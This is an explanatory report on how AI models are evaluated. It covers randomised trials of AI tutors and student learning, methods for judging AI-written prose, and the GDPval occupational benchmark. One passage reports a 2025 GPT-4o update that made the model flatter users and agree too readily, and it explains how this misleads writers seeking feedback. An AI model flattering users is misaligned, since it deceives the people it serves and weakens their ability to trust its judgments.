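Researchers often report learning gains in standard deviations, a measure of how widely students' scores vary. A gain of 0.1 standard deviations would lift an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that programmes with human tutors raise scores by about 0.3 standard deviations on average, enough to lift that student to the 62nd percentile.

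### Better practice, worse exams

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial at a large high school in Turkey. Nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11 had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in the autumn of 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with GPT Base, a GPT-4 chat interface much like ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which also ran on GPT-4 but included input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. A third used textbooks and notes, without AI.

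During practice, students with GPT Base solved 48% more problems than the group without AI, and students with GPT Tutor solved 127% more, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. All three groups then took a test without AI. Compared with the students who had practiced without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17% worse and the GPT Tutor group scored about the same.

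Suppose the students without AI solved 40% of their practice problems and scored 50% on the test. Given the trial's relative differences, the GPT Base group would have solved 59% in practice and scored about 42% on the test, and the GPT Tutor group would have solved 91% and scored 50%. Both tools would have looked very successful from practice scores alone, though neither raised test scores.

Bastani and colleagues think students used GPT-4 as a "crutch" and so missed the practice they needed. The hints in GPT Tutor largely prevented the harm, but its users learned no more than students with a textbook. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4, so no benchmark score for the model could have predicted which group would do worse. A current model would make fewer mistakes than GPT-4, but students could copy its answers just as easily.

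Programming courses have produced a milder version of this result. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Pankiewicz and Baker, in which 248 students at a European university took tests two months apart. Between the tests, some of them got feedback from GPT-4o on their coding errors. After the feedback was turned off, these students finished their assignments faster than the others but scored no higher. In a similar trial with 257 beginners, almost all the benefits disappeared when the feedback stopped.

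Guidance may help more than free use of a chatbot, but the evidence is uncertain. *Beyond Access* (2026) compares undergraduates in a statistics course who used a language model with guidance, used one freely or did not use one. The guided group had no consistent advantage during practice. On the last of three quizzes taken without help, it scored 23 points higher than the group without a model (plausible range 5 to 39). On the final exam, it scored 14 points higher (plausible range −3 to 31). The analysis grouped students by how they actually used the model, so the guided students may also have been more diligent.

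*Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026) reports a Carnegie Mellon University study of a system for a discrete mathematics course. The system combined a chatbot with structured feedback on students' own proofs. The researchers concluded that help from the chatbot alone may not carry over to independent assessments, but they found no sign that students who used the structured feedback did worse.

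Teachers can rely on AI in the same way. Sungu, one of the researchers behind the Turkish trial, later ran an experiment with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students at a chain of private schools in Turkey. Sungu told FutureEd that teachers seem to use AI to produce homework and lesson plans with very little interaction, and the results are not good enough.

### Trials in which students learned more

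The most favourable trial, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025), compared an AI tutor with a well-taught physics class at Harvard University. Each of the 194 undergraduates had one lesson with the AI tutor and one in class, where they worked on problems with other students and got feedback from instructors. Judging by a test straight after each lesson, they learned roughly twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. In a conference talk, Miller and Kestin described the gains as "approaching a standard deviation", which is about three times the average gain from human tutoring programmes.

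KQED reports that Kestin gave the tutor the same feedback notes he planned to use in class. Its instructions were to have students try a problem before it revealed the answer. Few students who use ChatGPT for homework have a lecturer's notes on every problem. The trial also compared one-to-one help with a class, so some of the gain may have come from letting students work at their own pace. Two lessons are too few to show whether the gain would last through a course.

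Google and Eedi tested LearnLM on 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools in May and June 2025. When a pupil got the first question in a mathematics unit wrong, Eedi's platform offered a written hint or a chat with a tutor. In some chats a human tutor wrote the messages, and in others LearnLM drafted them for a human tutor to approve or change. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* gives these success rates:

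| Help after a wrong answer | Same question, second attempt | First question on the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, supervised by a human tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

LearnLM's lead over written hints was 28 points when pupils retried the question they had just discussed, and 10 points on a new topic. Its lead over human tutors on the new topic was 5.5 points, with an interval from −1.4 to +12.4, so the two may have been equally good. Pupils reached even the new topic soon after getting help, so it is a weak test of what they remember.

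The supervisors approved 76% of LearnLM's messages with no change or a trivial one, such as deleting an emoji, and found five factual errors in 3,617 messages. Of their edits, 44% adjusted the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had understood and wanted to move on. The trial therefore tested LearnLM together with supervisors who could correct its pace. Oreopoulos and Low note that the platform presented the tutor to pupils as human, which may also have affected how hard the pupils tried.

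Tutor CoPilot, from researchers at Stanford University, suggests replies to a human tutor, who decides what to say to the pupil. In a randomised trial with about 900 tutors and 1,800 American school pupils, the share of pupils who mastered a topic rose by four percentage points, according to a summary by Orrerie. For pupils of the lowest-rated tutors, it rose by nine points. The larger gain would make sense if the suggestions mostly contain things that good tutors already know and weaker ones don't.

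Trials in West Africa have also found gains. Oreopoulos and Low cite a trial in 11 schools in Ghana of Rori, a mathematics tutor that pupils reach through WhatsApp. Pupils who had two sessions a week in school gained about 0.36 standard deviations more than the comparison group. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), Google's report on Sierra Leone, cites a World Bank evaluation in Nigeria as evidence that AI can support students effectively.

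One of the largest trials of a general-purpose model in schools took place in Sierra Leone. Google and Fab AI enrolled 1,763 students aged 13 or older, in 48 mathematics classes at 12 schools. They randomly chose half the classes to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their lessons for eight weeks. Students used Gemini 2.5 Pro for most of the trial and Gemini 3.0 Pro at the end. The classes that used Gemini gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, with an uncertainty range of 0.03 to 0.49.

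Teachers set the goals of each lesson, wrote the opening prompts, had students share a device in pairs and led a discussion afterwards. Teachers in the comparison classes got the same training but taught as usual, so the result measures the combined effect of the planned lessons, devices and Gemini. Students sought direct answers in only 5% of conversations, perhaps because a partner and a teacher were present.

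Students who were already good at mathematics benefited most. The gain rose by 0.195 standard deviations for each standard deviation of earlier attainment, so a student one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06 standard deviations. The report says that new classroom technology often widens the gap between stronger and weaker students, and that better AI alone won't close it.

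### Two years with Khanmigo

In these trials, a teacher or researcher gave students the AI at the right moment. Oreopoulos and Low instead studied what happens when students can decide for themselves whether to ask for help. They tested Khanmigo, an AI tutor that asks guiding questions and withholds answers, in daily remedial mathematics sessions at 18 middle schools in Tennessee over two school years, from 2024 to 2026. Khanmigo is part of Khan Academy, a website with lessons and exercises. Within each school, the researchers randomly assigned one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades continued their usual sessions, which included small-group teaching and practice software without a chatbot.

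Pupils with Khanmigo gained about 0.06 standard deviations more over a school year than pupils without it, and the difference rose to 0.08 in the second year. A difference of this size would move an average pupil up two or three percentiles. Earlier research suggests that pupils who spent the same time on Khan Academy's exercises without the AI would have gained about as much.

Most pupils hardly used the tutor. In the second year, 96% of them sent it at least one message, but the median pupil sent none on two-thirds of practice days and consulted it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that Khanmigo is ready for keen students who want a good tutor, but that "most students don't use it that way". Pupils also made little use of another AI tutoring programme. According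 to LA School Report, they averaged about two minutes a week in one school district and about five in another, when the schools expected two 30-minute sessions.

In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder focuses on a higher figure from the trial, an estimated gain of 0.14 standard deviations from a full year of active participation. That is a fair estimate of the programme's effect on pupils who stay in it, while the lower figures include those who left the remedial sessions, sometimes because they had improved. None of these figures separates the effect of Khanmigo from that of the exercises.

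Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo to start automatically during practice. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, tested a similar idea on 400 American adults who could not write an equation for the length of a fence around a field. The participants tried three such problems. After each attempt, one group saw the correct answer, another read a general explanation, a third read an explanation of their own mistake, and a fourth chatted with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which asked questions until they found the answer or ran out of turns.

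The researchers had predicted that the chat would take longer and teach no more than the explanations. It did take nearly twice as long, at 13 minutes, but participants who used it scored nine percentage points (0.24 standard deviations) higher on harder versions of the practice problems. They also found the session less frustrating. They did no better on questions that went beyond the practised skills. The test came on the same day, and the nine-point gain was only just statistically significant. The other groups could have tried two or three more problems in the extra six minutes, which might have helped them as much.

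### Do models with better tutoring scores teach better?

When a lab publishes a tutoring score, it encourages buyers to assume that students will learn more from a higher-scoring model. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of this assumption so far. Handshake AI, the company where the researchers work, funded the study. In the summer of 2026, 2,383 adults with a median age of 21 took a practice version of the mathematics or verbal part of the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school. They then spent an hour working with one of 13 AI tutors, working with a human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated videos, and took a second test without help.

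Students with an AI tutor gained 6.2 percentage points more than those who watched videos, and students with human tutors gained 7.0 points more than the video group. The 6.2-point difference is between one and a half and two extra right answers out of 27. The AI tutors ran on general-purpose models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, with fairly simple instructions.

Separately, 51 experienced GRE tutors compared the models' lesson plans and practice problems without knowing which model had written them. Their preferences clearly separated most of the models, and they particularly liked the work of Anthropic's Opus models. But for the 12 AI tutors that taught both subjects, Northcutt and colleagues could not detect any difference in how much students learned:

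| Tutor | Average gain in percentage points | Margin of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, extra-high reasoning | 16.0 | 13.7 to 18.4 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 15.7 | 13.4 to 17.9 |
| Human tutors | 14.9 | 12.4 to 17.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13.1 | 10.7 to 15.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 13.0 | 10.9 to 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.6 | 9.8 to 15.4 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 12.1 | 9.7 to 14.5 |
| Unrelated videos | 7.8 | 5.8 to 9.7 |

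Opus 5 came tenth of the 12. GPT-5.4 mini did about as well as Opus 5. Students disputed about 11% of its answers to mathematics practice problems. Gemma 4 31B, a small open model from Google, passed a statistical test of equivalence with the human tutors. It cost less than seven cents a session, while the tutors would typically charge $75.

The study rules out very large differences between the models, but they may still differ by a useful amount. With about 160 sessions per model, it could not distinguish a gap of less than three points from chance, and three points is about half of what an hour of AI tutoring added. It also had no group that practised GRE questions alone for an hour, so it can't show how much the conversation with the tutor contributed. The Khanmigo result is hard to interpret for the same reason.

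Reply speed might affect learning in ways that expert ratings don't measure. In mathematics, students who got faster replies sent more messages, those who sent more messages solved more practice problems, and those who solved more problems learned more. GPT-5.5 Pro took a median of 31 seconds to reply, and GPT-5.4 mini took two. But faster models did not produce larger gains overall, so speed is at most part of the explanation.

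Other studies also give little reason to expect students to learn more from a model with a higher score. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis of trials in universities, found no significant difference in learning between versions of ChatGPT, although GPT-4 beats GPT-3.5 on reasoning benchmarks. The paper attributes this to coursework rarely needing the newer model's extra ability. In the experiment with fences, people learned no more from explanations of their own mistakes than from general explanations, although tutoring rubrics usually reward a reply for identifying the mistake.

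*LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee and Park, 2026) analysed 14,637 replies to 203 students on a university AI course by how much of the work the model did for the student. This measure added little to predictions of the students' later exam results. But more than 95% of the replies explained the material or solved the problem outright, so the study could show little about what happens when a model does less of the work. The trial in Turkey could show this, and it found that the way the chatbot gave help made a large difference even though the model stayed the same.

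None of these studies shows that students learn more from a model with a higher tutoring score. Most compare products or teaching methods, and only StudentBench compares many current models with one another.

### Short trials and developers' own studies

Publication bias could make the favourable results look stronger than they are. With 50 students in each group, a difference must reach about 0.39 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.1 standard deviations and journals published only significant gains, every published trial of that size would overstate the effect by a factor of about four or more. Researchers can reduce this risk by registering trials in advance, because outsiders can then ask what happened to them. Google registered the Sierra Leone trial, the first of a series in several countries, and has promised to report on the others as they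 progress.

Novelty is harder to rule out as an explanation for the gains. Teachers in Sierra Leone said that students rushed to class for their sessions with Gemini, and eight weeks may have been too short for the excitement to fade. In Tennessee, the gains were larger in the second year than in the first, which counts against novelty as the explanation there. This doesn't prove that the effect lasts, because pupils also practised more in the second year. The meta-analysis found no significant difference between short and long trials.

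Many of the researchers have a stake in the result. Google's LearnLM team co-wrote the reports on the UK and Sierra Leone trials, and Kestin helped design the tutor that beat the Harvard class. In Sierra Leone, Google had an outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, write, administer and score the tests without knowing which students had used Gemini. This guards against biased scoring, but Google still chose the comparison and how to describe the result. Google's *Measuring the impact of AI on teaching and learning* equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. That sounds large partly because typical progress there is so slow, only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations a year by this conversion. The full trial report, *Teaching with Gemini*, also describes the gain as a move from the 50th to the 60th percentile, which is easier to compare with other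 trials.

The Tennessee trial, which Khan Academy had no part in designing or running, found a much smaller effect than Google's trial. The smaller effect may have little to do with the trial's independence, since the pupils, lessons and tools were so different. But the Tennessee trial is the better guide to what a school can expect if it gives pupils a tutor and leaves them to use it.

Very few studies check what students remember weeks later. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* and found that AI tutors can improve learning, depending on how the tutor teaches, how students engage with it and how researchers measure the result. They found especially little evidence on whether students retain what they learn or can apply it to new problems. In a companion experiment with one class in Tennessee, Oreopoulos and colleagues found that pupils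 who got help from an AI tutor were more likely to get the next question right because of it. On a short test a week later, the effect was positive but small and uncertain.

In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (May 2026), Mondal and Bhardwaj call on companies that sell educational AI to report whether students can do tasks without AI help after weeks or months. They call it "temporal collapse" to mistake success with a tool for lasting ability. They also ask conferences and journals to report results separately for students of different backgrounds and skill levels, because an average can hide inequality. Google's report on Sierra Leone separated results by students' earlier attainment, which showed that the gains there were uneven.

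Developers can object that such studies are slow and expensive. Northcutt and colleagues point out that new models can replace the ones in a study before researchers finish measuring retention. Mondal and Bhardwaj suggest using simulated students for quick estimates, but only after checking the simulations against real students. That check is essential because simulated patients poorly predicted how real people behaved in the Oxford medical trial. A company could also publish its immediate results at launch and add the delayed ones later. Even if it had replaced the model by then, schools would learn whether that way of teaching has lasting effects.

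## How writing is tested and whether the results hold up

Nobody can check the quality of a letter or a short story the way a school can check whether a lesson worked, by testing pupils afterwards. The quality of writing depends on its effect on readers, and readers want different things.

### What the labs claim about prose

In its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it trained the model to include only the context that matters, instead of repeating unnecessary information. A tester could easily check this by giving the model a long file, asking for a one-page summary and counting the sentences the reader didn't need. OpenAI reports no such figure in the post and relies on praise from customers. One of them, an executive at the trading firm Jane Street, says the model communicates about code in a way that developers find easier to follow.

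Anthropic did not say how many testers found Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 clearer than their predecessors, or how much clearer. Being clearer than the earlier models may also be a low standard, since *Vibe Check* (Parrott and Shipper, 2026), a review for the media company Every, described the first Fable as powerful but "slow and hard to understand".

Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, is more specific about the model's faults. The model's prose can be long and dense, its chat replies can have too little structure, and its summaries sometimes copy a source's wording without marking it as a quotation. Anthropic must have looked closely at the model's writing to find these faults. A program could check for some of them by measuring sentence length or searching summaries for phrases copied from the source, so the difficulty of judging literary taste can't explain why the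 launch tables contain no writing tests at all.

Anthropic also acknowledges in its September system card that the quality of Claude's output varies by language. A high score on Global MMLU, one of the card's two multilingual benchmarks, doesn't show whether a letter Claude writes in Polish would sound natural to a Polish reader.

### The decline in GPT-5.2

OpenAI has admitted that GPT-5.2 writes worse than its earlier models. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI* (2026) reports that a developer raised the problem at a town hall meeting in January 2026, after weeks of complaints that the model's prose was harder to read and less fluid. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, replied, "I think we just screwed that up." According to TechRadar's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘screwed up’ the writing quality on ChatGPT 5.2*, he explained that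 OpenAI had put most of its effort into intelligence, reasoning, coding and engineering, and that with limited capacity it sometimes neglects one thing while it concentrates on another.

Altman's statement is more direct evidence of a lab's priorities than usage data, because he runs OpenAI. But he was explaining how the company had divided its development effort, not how it chooses its tests. OpenAI may have measured GPT-5.2's writing before launch and accepted the decline.

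Altman also said that future versions would "hopefully" be much better at writing than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had promoted as more natural to talk to. Customers can't tell from the benchmark table for GPT-6 Astra, published about eight months later, whether OpenAI achieved this.

### Ways to score a story

Suppose a test asks for the opening of a story about a woman clearing out her late father's shed, and two models reply:

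> (A) Dust danced in the golden light. Every tool seemed to whisper her father's name, and she felt her heart break all over again.

> (B) Her father had labelled every jar except one. She shook it and held it up to the window. Teeth, or possibly gravel.

A checklist might require the opening to describe the shed, appeal to the senses, show the woman's grief and connect an object with her father. Opening A does all four. Opening B never mentions grief, so a strict grader would score it lower, but many readers would prefer it because they would want to know what is in the jar. Adding "avoids clichés" to the list would help only if the grader recognised "dust danced" as a cliché. Checklists work better for practical writing, such as an invitation that has to include a date and an address.

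Another method is to ask a language model which opening is better. The model may well choose the one closer to its own style. This preference is a bigger problem here than in medicine, because the test is supposed to measure style.

Public voting, as on Chatbot Arena, avoids this bias. But voters may vote quickly on a first impression, so a vote between two long stories may depend mostly on their opening paragraphs. A model trained on people's past choices can judge writing much more cheaply than a panel of readers, but its judgments reflect the taste of whoever made those choices.

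The scoring method can also change which model comes first. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, notes that on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Fable 5.2 beats Claude Opus 5.5 on the rubric score but trails it on Elo, 1,785 to 1,800. A 15-point Elo lead means winning about 52% of comparisons, so the two are nearly tied, but a buyer who saw only one of the scores could be misled.

### Expert readers and general readers

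The choice of readers can matter even more than the method. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI models with writers trained in leading American creative writing programmes. Both wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors, including Margaret Atwood, Salman Rushdie and Han Kang. Readers saw one human and one AI passage at a time, without knowing which was which, and chose which was better written and which was closer to the author's style.

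The study had 28 expert readers, who also wrote the human passages but never judged their own. Another 516 readers were college-educated members of the public. Together, the two groups made 10,920 judgments.

The researchers tested AI in two ways. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions as the human writers, along with examples. For 30 of the authors, they also fine-tuned a ChatGPT model, which means that they trained it further, on the author's complete works. The table shows how often readers chose the AI passage over the human one:

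| Readers and question | AI with instructions only | AI fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, style | 29% | 74% |
| Experts, quality | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 70% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues give the percentages for the fine-tuned model. Those for the other models follow from the odds ratios in the paper, which can make the preferences sound stronger than they were. For example, the experts' odds ratio for the style of the fine-tuned model was 8.16. If *p* is the share of comparisons that the AI passage wins, then:

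odds ratio = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] ÷ [(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*] = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)]²

The square root of 8.16 is about 2.9, so the AI passage won by 2.9 to 1, or 74% of the time. Similarly, the paper says the experts had "six- to eight-fold preferences" for human writing over writing by models that had only instructions, but the human passages won by less than three to one.

The first column is closer to what people get when they ask a chatbot for a story. There, when judging quality, experts clearly preferred the human passages, while general readers slightly preferred the AI ones. A lab could therefore report that its model writes better or worse than trained writers, depending on which group it asked.

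After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI passages. The experts' preference on quality was small, with a plausible range of about 52% to 63%. Fine-tuning and generating enough raw text for a novel cost a median of $81 per author, not counting the work of turning it into a publishable book. For six of the 30 authors, fine-tuning did not raise the share of readers who preferred the AI passage on quality, and training on more of an author's text made little difference.

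The comparison favoured the AI in some ways. The human writers were imitating somebody else, so the study doesn't show how readers would compare a model with these writers' own best work. The instructions also set out the content in detail, and a passage of 450 words can't show whether a writer can sustain a plot. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledged that the models of the time could not reliably sustain one over thousands of words, but expected this to change.

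It is also unclear what the experts disliked about the AI passages. They were less likely to choose passages that Pangram, an AI-text detector, rated as likely machine-written. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that fine-tuning changed the experts' preferences by removing recognisable quirks, such as clichés. But before fine-tuning, the stylistic features they measured accounted for only 16.4% of the link between Pangram's ratings and the experts' choices. The experts may have been reacting to quirks that the study didn't measure, or to weaknesses in the writing that accompany such quirks.

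The models in the study are now old, and much of the evidence on newer ones consists of users' impressions. *Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 Capabilities*, a round-up on the forum LessWrong, describes Fable 5.1's writing as "greatly improved", though some of Claude's habitual phrases remain. In *fable is good*, the novelist Robin Sloan admires how well Fable adapts to his unusual way of writing code but says that it can't match his prose. He thinks such models may be unable to, because even the oddest code involves far fewer choices than a paragraph. The fine-tuning results suggest that a model can come closer than Sloan expects, at least in a short passage. But an author may notice differences in his own style that other readers would miss.

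### Whether taste can be measured

One objection to all writing tests is that taste is personal, so a score only records what some people happened to like. The study allows a check on this, because it measured how often readers agreed. It used kappa, a statistic that removes the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The experts agreed with each other more than the general readers did when judging the quality of passages from models given only instructions. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.41 for the experts and 0.08 for the general readers. If chance agreement is 50%, two experts agreed about 70% of the time and two general readers about 54%.

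These figures limit how well any judge can do. Suppose that for every pair of passages, 64% of general readers prefer one and 36% prefer the other. Two readers picked at random will agree 54% of the time (0.64² + 0.36²), and a judge that always picks the more popular passage will match a random reader 64% of the time. No judge that gives everyone the same answer can do better at that level of agreement. The limit is lower if opinion is more evenly split on some pairs than on others. For the experts, the same calculation gives a limit of about 82%.

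So the objection is largely right about general readers. A poll can still find their average preference, but it needs many votes. With 100 independent votes, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, too wide to distinguish 57% from an even split. With 1,000 votes, it is about three points. Even then, the average is a poor guide to what a particular reader will enjoy. A judge that learned that reader's taste might predict this better.

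The objection is much weaker for experts. They may have agreed on the first set of passages only because they all recognised the AI. But their kappa for quality rose to 0.67 when they judged the fine-tuned model, even though they chose its passages only 58% of the time. They must often have agreed on which passage was better both when it was the human's and when it was the AI's, which suggests that they shared a standard for the writing itself. That standard may reflect American creative writing programmes more than good writers everywhere, but a lab could state whose standard it used. Labs already report HealthBench scores even though physicians also disagree.

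### When people reward the wrong thing

Labs also use people's preferences to train their models. In its September card, Anthropic says it pays workers to help improve its models through "preference selection", among other tasks. If these workers share the tastes of the general readers in the study, training on their choices could make a model's prose more popular with the public and less popular with experts.

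OpenAI discovered a more serious risk in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. It withdrew the update within days. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

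OpenAI's usual tests had not revealed the problem, and its launch checks included no specific test for flattery. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers rightly felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway because the other signs were positive.

Flattery is a particular danger for people who use a model as an editor. Someone who shares the first chapter of a novel may enjoy hearing that it is brilliant and give the reply a thumbs-up, but would learn more from hearing that the plot doesn't start until page nine. A rating given right after the reply measures how the writer feels about the feedback. To find out whether it helped, a tester would have to ask other readers to compare the chapter before and after revision.

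An agreeable model may also write weaker fiction. Chakrabarty and colleagues quote the novelist Vauhini Vara, who calls ChatGPT's voice polite, predictable, inoffensive and upbeat, and says that great characters, plots and endings often have none of these qualities.

### Many good stories that are all alike

Suppose 30 pupils ask the same model for a story about a lost dog, and in every story a lonely neighbour turns out to have been feeding it. A judge who reads one story might give it eight out of ten. If the others are equally well written, the average score will also be eight, even though a teacher who reads all 30 will find them repetitive. Pairwise comparison of one model's story with another's has the same weakness, because the judge doesn't see how much the first model repeats itself.

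To detect the repetition, a tester has to compare the model's stories with one another. Thirty stories make 435 pairs, and a program or a reader could rate how similar each pair is in plot, names and phrasing. The test would still need a separate score for quality, since a model could produce 30 very different stories by writing nonsense.

Habitual phrases are a small example of the same problem. A reader may like a striking phrase the first time, and only regular users notice that the model uses it every week. That may be one reason complaints about "Claudisms" come from people who use Claude often. A test that scores one answer at a time could miss the repetition.

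Chakrabarty and colleagues cite earlier research which found that relying on AI for creative writing makes new work less diverse as a whole. They did not measure how similar the passages in their own study were, but their AI-detector results offer indirect evidence. They instructed models from three companies to imitate 50 very different authors, and the detector Pangram still identified 97% of the passages as machine-written, so the passages must have had something in common regardless of the author being imitated. Pangram identified only 3% of the passages generated after fine-tuning. However, a detector may pick up on patterns that no reader would notice, so a low detection rate doesn't prove that the fine-tuned model's stories would feel different from one another.

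## Tests drawn from many occupations

Some benchmarks take their tasks from many occupations, so a single score covers nurses, editors and accountants as well as programmers. For example, OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks require finished pieces of work, such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a stage plan for a touring band.

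### How OpenAI chose the occupations

Patwardhan and colleagues chose the occupations by economic weight:

1. They took the sectors that contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. Nine qualified, from real estate (13.8%) down to information (5.4%), which includes the news media.
2. GPT-4o labelled the tasks in each occupation as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its work was digital, with more weight for tasks that are frequent, important and relevant to the job.
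3. In each sector, they picked the five qualifying occupations with the largest total pay. Retail has only four, so there are 44 occupations instead of 45.

These are the occupations closest to medicine and writing, with software developers for comparison:

| Occupation | Sector | Total US pay (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Registered nurses | Health care | $323.1 |
| Medical and health services managers | Health care | $77.9 |
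| Pharmacists | Retail | $45.1 |
| Nurse practitioners | Health care | $40.6 |
| Medical secretaries | Health care | $37.9 |
| Producers and directors | Information | $16.6 |
| Editors | Information | $8.2 |
| Reporters and journalists | Information | $4.4 |
| Software developers | Professional services | $239.2 |

Each occupation has 30 tasks, so nurses, nurse practitioners and pharmacists together have three times as many as software developers. Few of the tests that labs publicise include more patient care than programming.

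Doctors are missing, probably because employment statistics split them into specialties such as cardiology and emergency medicine. Perhaps no single specialty had enough total pay to reach the top five, and some may not have qualified as digital work.

Teachers are missing because of the first step. The nine chosen sectors make up 75.7% of GDP. Education is not one of them, so its share must be 5% or less. That share is small partly because national accounts count public schools under government. Public school teachers' pay helped government to qualify, with 11.3% of GDP. But Patwardhan and colleagues placed each occupation in the sector that employs most of its members, which for teachers is education. The occupations chosen to represent government are compliance officers, administrative managers, social workers, police supervisors and recreation workers. The digital test might have excluded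 teachers anyway, although registered nurses and recreation workers passed it.

A sector's share of GDP is also a poor guide to how much people rely on a model for its work. Tutoring, for example, is a common request on ChatGPT. Once an occupation is in the test, its economic weight doesn't affect how many tasks it gets. Concierges have as many tasks as registered nurses, whose total pay is about 180 times as large.

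Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to GDPval's method for a different reason. They argue that many tasks already aren't worth the price of the strongest models, so a benchmark should cover the fields where those models will matter most. Their own test has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, finance, law and software engineering. None of the fields is teaching, patient care or writing. This selection suits investors tracking the most expensive models, but it is little help to a school that will use whatever model it can afford.

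### Comparing models with professionals

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each wrote a request, usually with files to work from, and supplied the finished product. At least three people then reviewed every task. An average task takes a professional about seven hours.

To score a model, other experts in the same occupation read the request and rank two or more unlabelled pieces of work, including one by a professional. They can sometimes guess which is the professional's, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Pairs of experts agreed about 71% of the time.

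Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, with experts judging 47.6% of its work to be as good as the professional's or better. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%, according to Arora (2025) in *GDPVAL*.

These percentages partly reflect presentation. Claude Opus 4.1 had a higher overall score than GPT-5 and stood out for formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. A hospital might reasonably prefer the model that made fewer mistakes. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares until the researchers told it to check its files for these and other formatting errors before submitting them. The instructions eliminated the squares and raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points.

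A win rate also doesn't show how bad the losses are. Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to rate work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's. These experts rated it acceptable but weaker about half the time, and bad or catastrophic 29% of the time. In the other 23% of ratings, they disagreed with the first expert and preferred the model's version. About 3% of all the ratings were catastrophic, meaning errors on the scale of a wrong diagnosis or advice that would cause physical harm. If GPT-5 lost about 60% of its comparisons, that would be roughly one catastrophic result in every 55 pieces of work. An office could tolerate that rate if somebody checks each document, but a patient reading the answer alone has no such check.

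Checking takes time, however. On the public tasks, professionals needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review a model's version. Suppose a professional tries GPT-5 once and redoes the task whenever the result isn't good enough. With a win rate of 39% and about 4.5 minutes for the model to finish, the expected time is:

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

That is only 11% less time than doing the work unaided, although the model alone is 90 times as fast. If nothing else changed, GPT-5.2's score of 70.9% would reduce the expected time to about 231 minutes. The calculation leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes that the reviewer misses, which Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge can be disproportionately expensive in some fields.

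### Ranking models against each other

OpenAI left GDPval out of its benchmark table for GPT-6 Astra. It gave no reason, but the cost of grading may have been a factor. In the original study, experts graded each model nine times on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 times in all. Each grading took more than an hour, so grading one model would take one professional about a year of full-time work, though experts can save time by ranking several models together.

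The table does include Agents' Last Exam, which has more than 1,500 tasks from 55 occupations, according to The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’*. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% on it. The table also includes GDPval's tasks indirectly, through the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of several benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra came fourth of the six models on that index. The GDPval tasks have a weight of 20% in the index, more than any other test, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*.

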